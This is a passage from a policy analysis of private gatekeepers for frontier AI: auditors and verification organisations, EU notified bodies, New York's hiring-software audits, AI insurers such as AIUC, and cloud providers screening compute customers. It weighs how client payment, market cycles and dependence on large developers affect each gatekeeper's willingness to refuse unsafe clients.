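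It would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the AI industry. The office would also identify obstacles to a "competitive and robust" market. Congress evidently hopes for both more competition and more independence, but the two could easily conflict when IVOs have so few clients.

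### The argument over competing verifiers

The case for IVOs comes largely from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and move too slowly to keep them current. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators that can deliver them, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would reward a regulator that found a cheaper or less intrusive way to reach the same level of safety.

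Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary certification scheme in 2025. Developers certified by an approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury and damage claims, but it failed, and Connecticut has opted for only a pilot.

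One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Supporters answer that every verifier must meet the government's standard to keep its licence, so competition can affect price, speed and method but can't push safety below that standard. Ball would also remove developers' legal protection if the government withdrew their certifier's approval, which gives them a reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

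This answer is sound if the government can tell when a verifier has fallen below the minimum standard. The record in other markets is discouraging. The SEC recognised the rating agencies whose AAA grades collapsed after 2007, and BF Borgers kept signing accounts long after inspectors had found its audits deficient. In both cases regulators had the power to act but lacked timely proof or the will to act. Ball's penalty could make regulators even more reluctant to act, since withdrawing one certifier's approval might expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits at once.

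Reputation might help where regulators are slow, but most of these verifiers will be new. Langenbucher warns that new AI auditors have little reputation to lose. This warning applies especially to a firm set up to serve two or three developers. Some critics would rather make developers buy insurance, because an insurer has to pay for its own misjudgments.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members, including Google and Meta, would have to pay for the audits, objects instead that no standards for them exist. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier safety has no standards yet that most auditors accept. NetChoice's claim is a little too broad, because there is an international standard for AI management systems, ISO 42001, and Schellman certified Anthropic under it in 2025. But that standard covers whether a company has sensible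 procedures and doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give.

If all auditors used the same test, AI companies would find it harder to shop for a lenient one, but the test itself could be too easy if the companies write it. According to Mascellino, the companies that signed the White House accord will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If auditors adopt these standards, their clients will have decided how hard the test is, even if every auditor applies it equally strictly.

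### Notified bodies in Europe

The European Union has long used private verifiers that compete for clients. National governments approve organisations, often companies, as "notified bodies" that check whether products such as medical devices meet EU law. The EU's AI Act extends this system to some high-risk AI, mainly biometric systems and AI inside products that already need such a check. Most other high-risk systems need only the developer's own assessment, and notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

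The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body, but the AI Act makes it harder to shop around for approval than SB 315 does. An applicant must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws an approval must inform the others. In the refusal formula, this lowers the chance that a refused client gets approval elsewhere, because the next notified body will know where to look for the fault. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability, whereas the American bill would make IVOs largely immune from liability.

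Licensing did not keep all notified bodies strict in the past. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with serious design flaws and found notified bodies willing to help them sell it. Their investigation showed that a determined client could find a lenient verifier, but not how common such verifiers were. The EU later tightened its rules for medical devices.

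### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has had a market in compulsory AI audits since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may use software that scores or ranks job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one without breaking the law. The employer or the software company chooses and pays the auditor, but the city's rules exclude auditors that helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in either company. As written, these safeguards closely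 resemble those in SB 315.

Employers have published very few audits. In *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for evidence of compliance at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling candidates about the software. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool largely replaces human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, and outsiders usually can't check that decision.

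*Auditing Work*, also from 2024, draws on interviews by Groves and colleagues with 16 people who worked with the law. Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and software companies. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and several types of firm were selling different services as audits. Desai feared that two companies could fulfil the same commitment with very different assessments, and something close to this had already happened in New York.

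The city did little to find violations. When New York State's comptroller examined its enforcement in 2025, the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17.

None of this demonstrates that auditors gave false clearances, and with so few published reports it would be difficult to find out. Employers that wanted to avoid an unfavourable audit could more easily conclude that the law did not apply to them than find a lenient auditor. Frontier developers will find it harder to claim they are exempt, because whether SB 315 applies depends on computing power and revenue, and a missing audit from OpenAI or Google would be obvious. They have more room to argue about which systems, risks and records the auditor should examine, and New York's auditors had trouble with that.

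### What refusing a frontier developer would cost

For an auditor that serves only frontier developers, the number of clients strongly affects whether refusing one is profitable. Suppose its clients are equally valuable, a refused client always leaves, and being caught clearing a faulty model would put the auditor out of business. An auditor with two clients then loses half its business by refusing one, so clearing a faulty model is more profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 50%. That threshold falls to 17% with six clients and 1% with 100.

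The limits are lower if rivals might also refuse the client. In the earlier example, the client had a 36% chance of approval elsewhere with two rivals in the market. An auditor with two clients would then refuse if the chance of discovery were above 18%. The chance was only 2.5%, so clearing the model would be much more profitable than refusing.

Back-checks could change this incentive. If the government re-examined one assessment in five, the proportion back-checked in the Gujarat experiment, and always recognised a false clearance, the chance of discovery would rise to about 22% and refusing would be more profitable than clearing. If it recognised only half of them, the chance would be about 12% and clearing would still be more profitable. The FRONTIER Act's power to order extra assessments could therefore be enough to deter an IVO from giving false clearances, but only if the Commerce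 Department uses it often and employs people who can recognise a bad assessment.

A large accounting firm with hundreds of other clients would seem much safer, but only if an AI scandal would drive those clients away and the partner leading the developer's audit put the firm's interests first.

In the meantime, a shortage of auditors would make it easier for them to turn down developers. Six companies want to hire an auditor by the end of December, and few people have the necessary skills. An auditor that refuses one developer may therefore quickly find another, and its rivals may be too busy to take the client it refused. Both advantages will shrink as more firms enter the market, because the number of auditors can grow much faster than the number of frontier developers.

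## Insurers

Unlike an auditor, an insurer promises to pay for certain harms, so it loses money whenever a client causes one, even if nobody thinks the insurer was careless. In the refusal formula, this makes the cost of approving a bad client much more certain, provided the victim can trace the harm to the client.

Insurers also have a reason not to be too strict, because an insurer that charges too much loses the client to a rival. However, it loses money on claims if it charges too little. Weil (2026) concludes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers make money by judging risks accurately. That is probably true in the long run, but insurers have sometimes gone years without checking their clients closely.

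### From questionnaire to refusal

Insurers usually begin their checks with a questionnaire. A company seeking directors' liability insurance, which pays when shareholders sue its directors and officers, has to describe past lawsuits, planned acquisitions and any known problem that could lead to a claim. Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed people in this market and found that underwriters, who decide which clients to accept and at what price, also studied public records and questioned senior managers. If a client lies, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and refuse to pay.

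Some insurers then inspect the client. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation*, condensed from a paper by law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, describes pollution insurers that send engineers to examine landfills and waste disposal. An AI insurer can test a chatbot that has no accident record by trying many ways to make it misbehave.

Insurers can encourage a precaution by charging less to customers who take it, without requiring it. Car insurers often gave a 20% discount to owners who installed Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Each owner could decide whether the discount was worth the cost of the device. Ben-Shahar and Logue see this as an advantage over government rules that require the same precaution from everyone.

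An exclusion removes one kind of claim from the policy, such as any claim involving AI. A condition keeps claims covered only while the client does something, such as passing a test every quarter. The insurer can also refuse to renew. Most business liability policies last a year, so each year the insurer can reconsider the client and the client can look for another insurer.

A company can usually go ahead without insurance, but it may lose customers. Businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the right cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the study.

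### Insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. Insurers have data on what goes wrong, and they profit from preventing it. Competition should help too, because an insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take clients from rivals. Their examples include American workers' compensation, where there is some direct evidence that linking premiums to an employer's injury record made workplaces safer.

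Other insurance scholars, including Daniel Schwarcz, doubt that insurers do this very often. They point out that insurance makes people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. If buying insurance makes a company's accidents 10% more frequent and the insurer's inspections remove most of that increase, the public is still worse off than if the company had never bought insurance.

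*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) accepts that this happens but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when the client already had too little reason to be careful. Frontier developers seem to fit that description, since they are racing one another and could not pay for a large enough disaster. Insurance can't do much to weaken a developer's fear of damages it would never have paid, and the premium adds a cost that rises with the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm that certified ElevenLabs, but did the underlying research before joining.

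The disagreement is therefore mostly about what insurers do in practice. In theory, competition rewards insurers for finding good precautions, but it can also reward them for asking fewer questions, because clients notice the questions immediately.

### Soft markets

Insurance tends to move in cycles. After heavy losses, insurers raise prices, ask more questions and cover less. Insurers call this a hard market. Higher prices bring higher profits, which attract new capital, and insurers then compete for clients by charging less and relaxing their standards. An underwriter told Baker and Griffith that in the soft market that follows, "questions either go away or they are not as substantial".

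Directors' liability insurance has recently been through another cycle. An index from the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer shows that prices rose for three years to a peak of 4.7 times their early 2018 level, then fell to 1.8 times by mid-2025. Leader's Edge (2025) reported that the high prices had attracted many new insurers and that demand then dropped suddenly in 2022. Matthew Kerman, a guest on Lowenstein Sandler's *New Year, New D&O Insurance Trends*, said underwriters were broadening cover rather than adding restrictions.

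Prices can fall without screening getting worse, since the earlier prices may have been too high. But if screening does get worse, insurers may not find out for years, because lawsuits take time to be filed and settled. Baker and Griffith note that at the start of a hard market insurers have to set aside more money for policies they have already sold. An insurer can therefore look profitable while it is accepting bad clients, and the underwriter who accepted them may have changed jobs by the time the claims come in.

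### Directors' insurers that rarely checked

Insurers that cover a company's directors have good reason to monitor the company, because shareholder lawsuits can be very expensive. But *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2006) found through interviews that insurers did not monitor how companies were run during the policy or control legal costs after a lawsuit began, although they did try to choose good clients at the start. Baker and Griffith partly blame the managers, who buy the insurance with the company's money and would rather not be monitored by an insurer.

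A former head of one of these insurers explained this in more detail in The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors* (2006). The insurer had offered advice on preventing lawsuits, expecting it to attract clients, but few companies wanted even free advice if it took up managers' time. A single rival offering similar cover without making companies "jump through hoops" was enough to defeat the idea. Prices were already so low that the insurer couldn't offer a meaningful discount to companies that followed its advice. It was also harder to show that good management prevented lawsuits than to show that sprinklers prevented fires.

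In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) blames too little competition instead. About 95% of companies keep the same insurer from one year to the next. An insurer that expects to keep a client can pay a claim now and recover the money through higher premiums later, so it has little need to prevent the claim. Verstein therefore proposes requiring companies to change insurers at least every five years.

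These explanations are compatible if clients rarely leave because their insurers rarely ask them to do anything unpleasant. In that case, a high renewal rate is little evidence of how easily a strict insurer would lose clients. Similarly, counts of opinion shopping did not include companies that kept an accommodating auditor.

*D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* (2024) describes directors' insurers starting to monitor how companies manage climate risk. It also describes clients that valued the insurers' advice and were willing to make reforms.

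### Cyber insurance before and after ransomware

American insurers paid out about 32% of their cyber insurance premiums in claims in 2017, 45% in 2019 and 67% in 2020, according to regulators' figures in *Don't Cry for the Cyber Insurance Industry* (Peterson, 2022). This share, called the loss ratio, excludes the insurer's running costs. Among the 20 largest groups in 2020, it ranged from about 25% to 114% (Carrier Management, 2021), so at least one paid more in claims than it collected in premiums.

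The main cause was a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers had not expected it. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them. Many insurers avoided more accurate assessments because they feared annoying clients and losing them to competitors.

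Peterson, however, describes 2017 and 2018 as highly profitable years when underwriting was less rigorous but insurers did not compete much on price. Insurers may have been careless because they were making so much money. Cyber insurance is therefore clear evidence that insurers can neglect screening, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause.

The losses made insurers stricter. They doubled or tripled many clients' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout adds that insurers now agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login, and continuously scan clients' systems for weaknesses. By 2022 the loss ratio on standalone cyber policies had fallen by 23 percentage points to 43%, according to the rating agency AM Best in Carrier Management (2023).

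That fall doesn't show that clients became much safer. If an insurer with a 66% loss ratio charges 50% more for the same policies and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 44%. AM Best credited closer scrutiny as well as higher prices, but ransomware attacks had also slowed.

An insurer can also reduce its claims without making anyone safer. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings, even with the client, because the findings might help someone sue. This made lawsuits harder to win, but it also made it harder for the client to prevent the next attack.

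### Exclusions for AI

Most older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes even though the insurers never priced that risk or screened for it. CSIS describes a July 2026 report by AIUC and others that estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" cover.

CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from some policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April 2026. Most of the filings use standard forms that became available in January. W.R. Berkley drafted broader wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose its cover just because someone accused it of using AI. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, so the number of approved filings overstates how much cover has disappeared so far.

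Standard forms probably make exclusions easier to impose. An insurer might lose clients to a rival if it were the only one to exclude AI, but clients can't gain much by moving if every insurer uses the same wording.

*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) suggests that losing insurance will push companies towards stronger safety standards. Losing cover may well make them more cautious about using AI at all. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly and one that doesn't test it, so it rewards safety only if another insurer will sell the missing cover to the safer company.

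Some insurers have started to do that:

- AIUC arranges up to $50 million of cover per client for AI agents, on condition that they are certified under its AIUC-1 standard.
- Armilla, whose backers include underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, offers up to $25 million for losses from inaccurate or underperforming AI and for breaches of regulations.
- Testudo covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI.
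- Munich Re, which has sold AI cover since 2018, pays when a system does worse than an agreed target, such as a maximum error rate.

These policies fit Ben-Shahar and Logue's theory much better than the exclusions do. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgage applications before insuring it. The market is still small, so insurers have had little chance to undercut one another's requirements. If the market grows, a client that finds AIUC's quarterly tests too burdensome may switch to an insurer that requires only a questionnaire.

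CSIS thinks AI insurance needs to mature faster than cyber insurance, which took roughly 20 years. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, legal scholars whom CSIS cites, are more optimistic. They expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop much as the cyber market did, and point out that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

### Cover for frontier developers

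OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. The FRONTIER Act's financial threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage, more than three times that amount. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Trout writes that insurers are unwilling to offer explicit cover for AI catastrophes, and neither Trout nor CSIS names an insurer that does.

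Insurers are especially worried that one mistake could lead to thousands of claims at once. A fire insurer can cover houses in many cities because the houses are unlikely to all burn down on the same day. But if 2,000 businesses use the same faulty model and each claims $5 million, the total is $10 billion. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that supply frontier models.

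OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. This can be a sensible way to save for future claims. But a captive is almost useless as a gatekeeper, because it would have to refuse to insure its owner.

### One firm in three roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, checks whether products meet it and arranges the insurance. Developers generally pay AIUC tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for certification. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's founders said they don't expect to repeat the mistakes of the credit rating agencies. They argued that Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas AIUC also loses money when the clients it approves cause large losses. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC.

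Other insurers bear the risk. They pay AIUC according to the profit they make on the policies, so large losses would reduce or eliminate its income, and its partners might stop working with it. This could be a strong incentive, because one huge claim might wipe out AIUC's commission on many other clients. Combining the roles also gives the insurers detailed test results, which are especially useful for a product with no history of claims.

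But the arrangement doesn't remove the client-pays problem. AIUC receives its certification fee before anyone knows whether the product is safe, and it loses that fee if it turns the client away. If a client buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC has no share of a policy's profit to lose. The founders said almost all valuable uses of AI would need independent testing, but not every AI product would need insurance. Outsiders could easily assume that every AIUC certificate has an insurer's money behind it.

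AIUC also has an interest in how demanding the standard is, since a stricter version might prevent losses but could also put off developers. It consults on changes with the companies it certifies, researchers, and large businesses that buy AI products. The buyers will probably push for strictness about mistakes that would cost them money, but none of these groups represents bystanders.

AIUC's founders also have links to other parts of AI safety. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, states in its author notes that Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of METR and that Rune Kvist sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety and used to work at Anthropic. These connections give AIUC useful expertise, but they also make it harder to find a knowledgeable outsider to check its work.

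A partner insurer could check AIUC's approvals itself by retesting some of the products, since it would pay for any mistakes. It would have less reason to do this in a soft market, when it might worry more about losing AIUC's business to another insurer.

### Weil's mandatory insurance

Weil, a law professor, proposed in July 2026 requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, with the insurer taking the place of the IVO. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge whether each model was safe. The insurer could hire the same experts an IVO would, but they would work for a company that lost money if they were wrong. Policies would cover a developer's whole business, and the insurer would reassess it after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model.

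The proposal relies partly on the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Supporters of IVOs often cite UL as an example of successful private certification, since manufacturers pay it to test their products. Weil points out that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid for fire damage and so needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous. In Weil's account, UL earned its authority while it answered to those insurers.

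Weil thinks payment by manufacturers works today because the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it could injure, so they want serious testing. A frontier model can harm people who have never used it, which is a good reason not to assume that an IVO would turn out like UL. But UL's present success suggests that insurers' money isn't always necessary if customers have enough reason to care.

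Under this proposal, a developer would still choose and pay its insurer. It could look for a lenient one, but that insurer would have to pay for the harm it covered, whereas an independent verification organization (IVO) would be largely immune from liability. The experience of soft markets, when insurers compete by lowering premiums and loosening terms, suggests that some insurers would accept that risk anyway. The law would also have to stop developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

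Insurers might struggle to price risks that have hardly any history. Weil replies that they need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover, and can charge more when the evidence is thin. Trout gives an encouraging example from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the government estimated one for every 20,000 years.

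### Losses beyond the insurer's capital

Weil concedes that this incentive fails for extreme catastrophes. Like any other gatekeeper, an insurer can't lose more than it has, so for these risks it would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes the same point about developers.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm and a separate 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion. Its insurer can pay at most $1 billion. The last row of the table shows the effect of a safeguard that would halve both chances.

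| | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $500 million | $5m | $5m |
| 0.1% chance of $100 billion | $100m | $1m |
| Total | $105m | $6m |
| Saving from the safeguard | $52.5m | $3m |

If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, it is well worth having. But it saves the insurer only $3 million, so the insurer can't offer a large enough discount to cover the cost. If the insurer requires the safeguard anyway, the developer can save money by switching to one that doesn't, even if both insurers have judged the risk accurately.

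Weil argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during testing, also make catastrophes less likely. That is probably right, and the safeguard in the example reduces both risks. But because the insurer counts only $6 million of the $105 million in expected harm, it will still ask for too little of the safeguard.

Weil would therefore keep some government oversight of extreme risks and make insurers disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones. Courts could also impose punitive damages on a developer after a near miss, while it can still pay. Another option is to make all frontier developers share the cost of any one developer's catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do. This would make more money available for victims and give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

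The safeguard in the example would pay for itself only if at least $15 billion were available for claims. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A pool of that size might justify the safeguard, but only if the pool could require it. The insurer responsible for the first $500 million would save only $2.75 million a year.

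## Cloud and computing providers

A cloud provider can stop its customers much faster than an insurer can but, unlike an insurer, does not pay for the harm they cause. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and most developers rent at least some of them.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave the first full account of how governments could use this power. They wanted providers to protect models from theft, keep records of who uses how much computing, verify that customers are doing what they say, and cut off those that break the rules. Providers already keep most of the records for billing, and they already close accounts. Verification is the difficult part. (Cloud firms also run catalogues of ready-made models, but these work more like app stores.)

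### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses but has promised not to look at what the customer runs. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and studied the privacy policies of others to find out what providers know about their customers.

| Information | Does the provider usually have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
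| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| How hard each chip is working | At some providers | Partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| Code, training data and other settings | No | No need, since the provider doesn't look |

A cloud provider can use a customer's bill alone to estimate how much computation the customer ran. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed in use and the time in seconds. For example, 40,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act.

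The pattern of use helps a provider guess what its chips are doing. A large training run keeps them steadily busy, with heavy traffic among the machines and little to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues describe software that used such signs to tell different kinds of AI work apart with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves. If ten of a provider's 1,000 large workloads were unreported frontier training runs, software with a 5% error rate would still flag about 50 other workloads along with nine or ten of the unreported runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no one has systematically tested how well such software copes with customers who try to fool it.

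A provider cannot determine from any of this whether a model is dangerous. Newer chips have a protected area that might one day let a customer prove, without showing anyone the model, that it had run a particular safety test, but Heim and colleagues say the technique still needs validation in practice. For now a provider is closer to one of Kraakman's "bouncers" than to a "chaperone". It could enforce a rule such as "no frontier training run without an audit" if someone else did the audit.

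### Checking a customer

A know-your-customer check verifies who a customer is and what it will use the service for. Banks have long done this to catch money launderers. For computing, Heim and colleagues and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. The provider picks out customers that want enough linked chips to train a frontier model.
2. It confirms each customer's legal identity from documents, tax details and bank accounts.
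3. It finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and checks those names against government lists of restricted companies and people. For a suspicious customer, it might commission an intelligence report.
4. It asks what the computing is for.
5. It compares the answer with the pattern of use, and sets warnings for when the customer's total approaches a legal threshold.
6. If something doesn't fit, it asks for evidence, slows or stops the work, or informs the government.

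A customer can try to avoid detection by splitting its work among several providers. If it uses them one after another, each will still see chips working at the speed of a frontier training run, so Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. If it uses them at the same time, its machines at each provider have to exchange data with those at the others, and providers can measure that traffic. But no provider knows how much a customer rents elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that providers would probably need a shared platform to detect split work. Such a platform would also help stop refused customers from shopping for another provider if providers used it to report refusals, as notified bodies in Europe must.

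These checks suit training better than everyday use. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training usually involves a large, identifiable customer with a long-running job, while a finished model may receive a huge number of small requests, many from other software. A provider could know the company renting its machines well and still be unaware that a scammer is using that company's voice agent.

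### Clients that are hard to refuse

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to the quarterly filing reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Some of that revenue may be for things other than computing. In August, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%, based on earlier filings.

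Microsoft depends on OpenAI far more than Arthur Andersen depended on Enron. It is also less likely than Andersen was to lose its other customers over one client's misconduct, since a company that uses Excel has little reason to drop it if OpenAI releases a dangerous model. In the refusal formula, *F* is therefore very large and *R* is probably modest.

Future orders can be even more concentrated. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in commercial orders it had not yet delivered. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in its 2025 financial year.

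Specialist providers, which mainly rent out AI chips, can depend heavily on a single client. CoreWeave, one of the largest, disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that Microsoft provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. It had also borrowed heavily to buy chips, using customer contracts as security, so losing a major client could have left it unable to repay its lenders. These firms compete with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for the same developers. New garages in New York were especially lenient in vehicle emissions tests when they had competitors nearby. New cloud firms have similar reasons to be lenient, but there is no comparable study of whether they screen customers less.

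### Owning part of the client

Some providers also own part of the developers they would have to refuse to serve. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft also agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. If one of Anthropic's providers refused to serve it, Anthropic could turn to another that also owned part of it.

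A cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer loses more money if it refuses to serve that developer. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, as OpenAI was in late 2025, and losing a provider would reduce its value by 10%. A provider that owned 27% of the developer would lose $13.5 billion on its shares, on top of the lost business. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such partnerships have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports to the government, because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on the partnerships.

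A provider with a stake in a developer will tend to want the developer to take about the same risks that its other shareholders want. The provider loses money if a disaster ruins the developer, but its loss is limited to its stake, and it shares in the profit if a gamble succeeds. It may also get better information than an ordinary supplier.

Google trains its AI models in its own data centres, so to act as a gatekeeper, Google Cloud would have to cut off Google's own researchers. It would face the same conflict of interest as a captive insurer asked to refuse its parent company. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of computing, but someone outside the company would have to enforce them.

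### Scarce and spare chips

The cost of refusing a customer also depends on how many others are waiting. Suppose a provider finds a serious problem when checking a customer whose contract would bring in $100 million over two years after electricity costs.

When chips are scarce, the provider can rent the machines to someone else within a month, so losing the customer costs about $4 million. Other providers are nearly full, so say the customer has a 30% chance of finding room elsewhere. The expected cost of refusing is then about $1.3 million. When chips are plentiful, the machines might stand idle for a year, which would cost $50 million, and the customer might have a 90% chance of finding another supplier. The expected cost of refusing rises to $45 million. If the provider expects accepting the customer to cost it $5 million in fines and lost reputation, it will refuse when chips are scarce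 and accept when they are plentiful.

The market can shift quickly between shortage and glut. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 but only about $2 by late 2024, according to the cloud entrepreneur Eugene Cheah. By October 2025, chips were scarce again for the largest providers, and Microsoft said it expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. Many providers have since committed to building more data centres. If demand falls short of their expectations, they will have idle machines and large debts, and the pressure to relax their screening will be greatest then.

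Scarce computing power is much less help to a provider that needs to refuse one of its biggest clients. A provider with a waiting list can easily replace a customer that wants 1,000 chips, but it couldn't quickly replace $10 billion a quarter from OpenAI with ordinary customers. It may also have signed a multi-year contract, so it needs terms that let it stop service on safety grounds.

### Refusals under public pressure

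The best-known cloud refusals involved customers other than AI developers. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, rented its servers from Amazon. After a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend service, citing 98 posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline within days and sued, but a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore service. Parler returned on 15 February, after about five weeks offline, using SkySilk, a small Los Angeles provider.

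Amazon could read Parler's public posts, but it could not inspect a model in training in the same way. It had also complained to Parler about violent posts for several weeks without cutting off its service. After the attack, politicians and some Amazon employees demanded action, and it is hard to know whether Amazon would have acted without that pressure.

A cloud provider may know little about what a customer does with its services when the customer's data is confidential, as a 2025 case at Microsoft shows. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft had looked only at its own business records,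 such as accounts and e-mails, and had never opened the customer's files. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

According to GeekWire, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the country within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. The unit reportedly planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to The Guardian's request for comment. A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off had not harmed the military's operations. The source had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but campaigners who wanted Microsoft to go further also told reporters that it had disabled only "a small subset of services" for one unit (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

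In both cases the provider acted after outside events had drawn public attention to the client, and the client found or planned to use another provider. The same happened in 2010, when Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks after a US senator's staff asked about it, and WikiLeaks moved to European hosts. Amazon said the site had broken its terms and denied that it had acted because of the government's inquiry. Parler and WikiLeaks were tiny customers for Amazon, and the services Microsoft disabled were only part of its business with the Israeli military. These refusals are therefore weak evidence of how a provider would treat a client the size of OpenAI.

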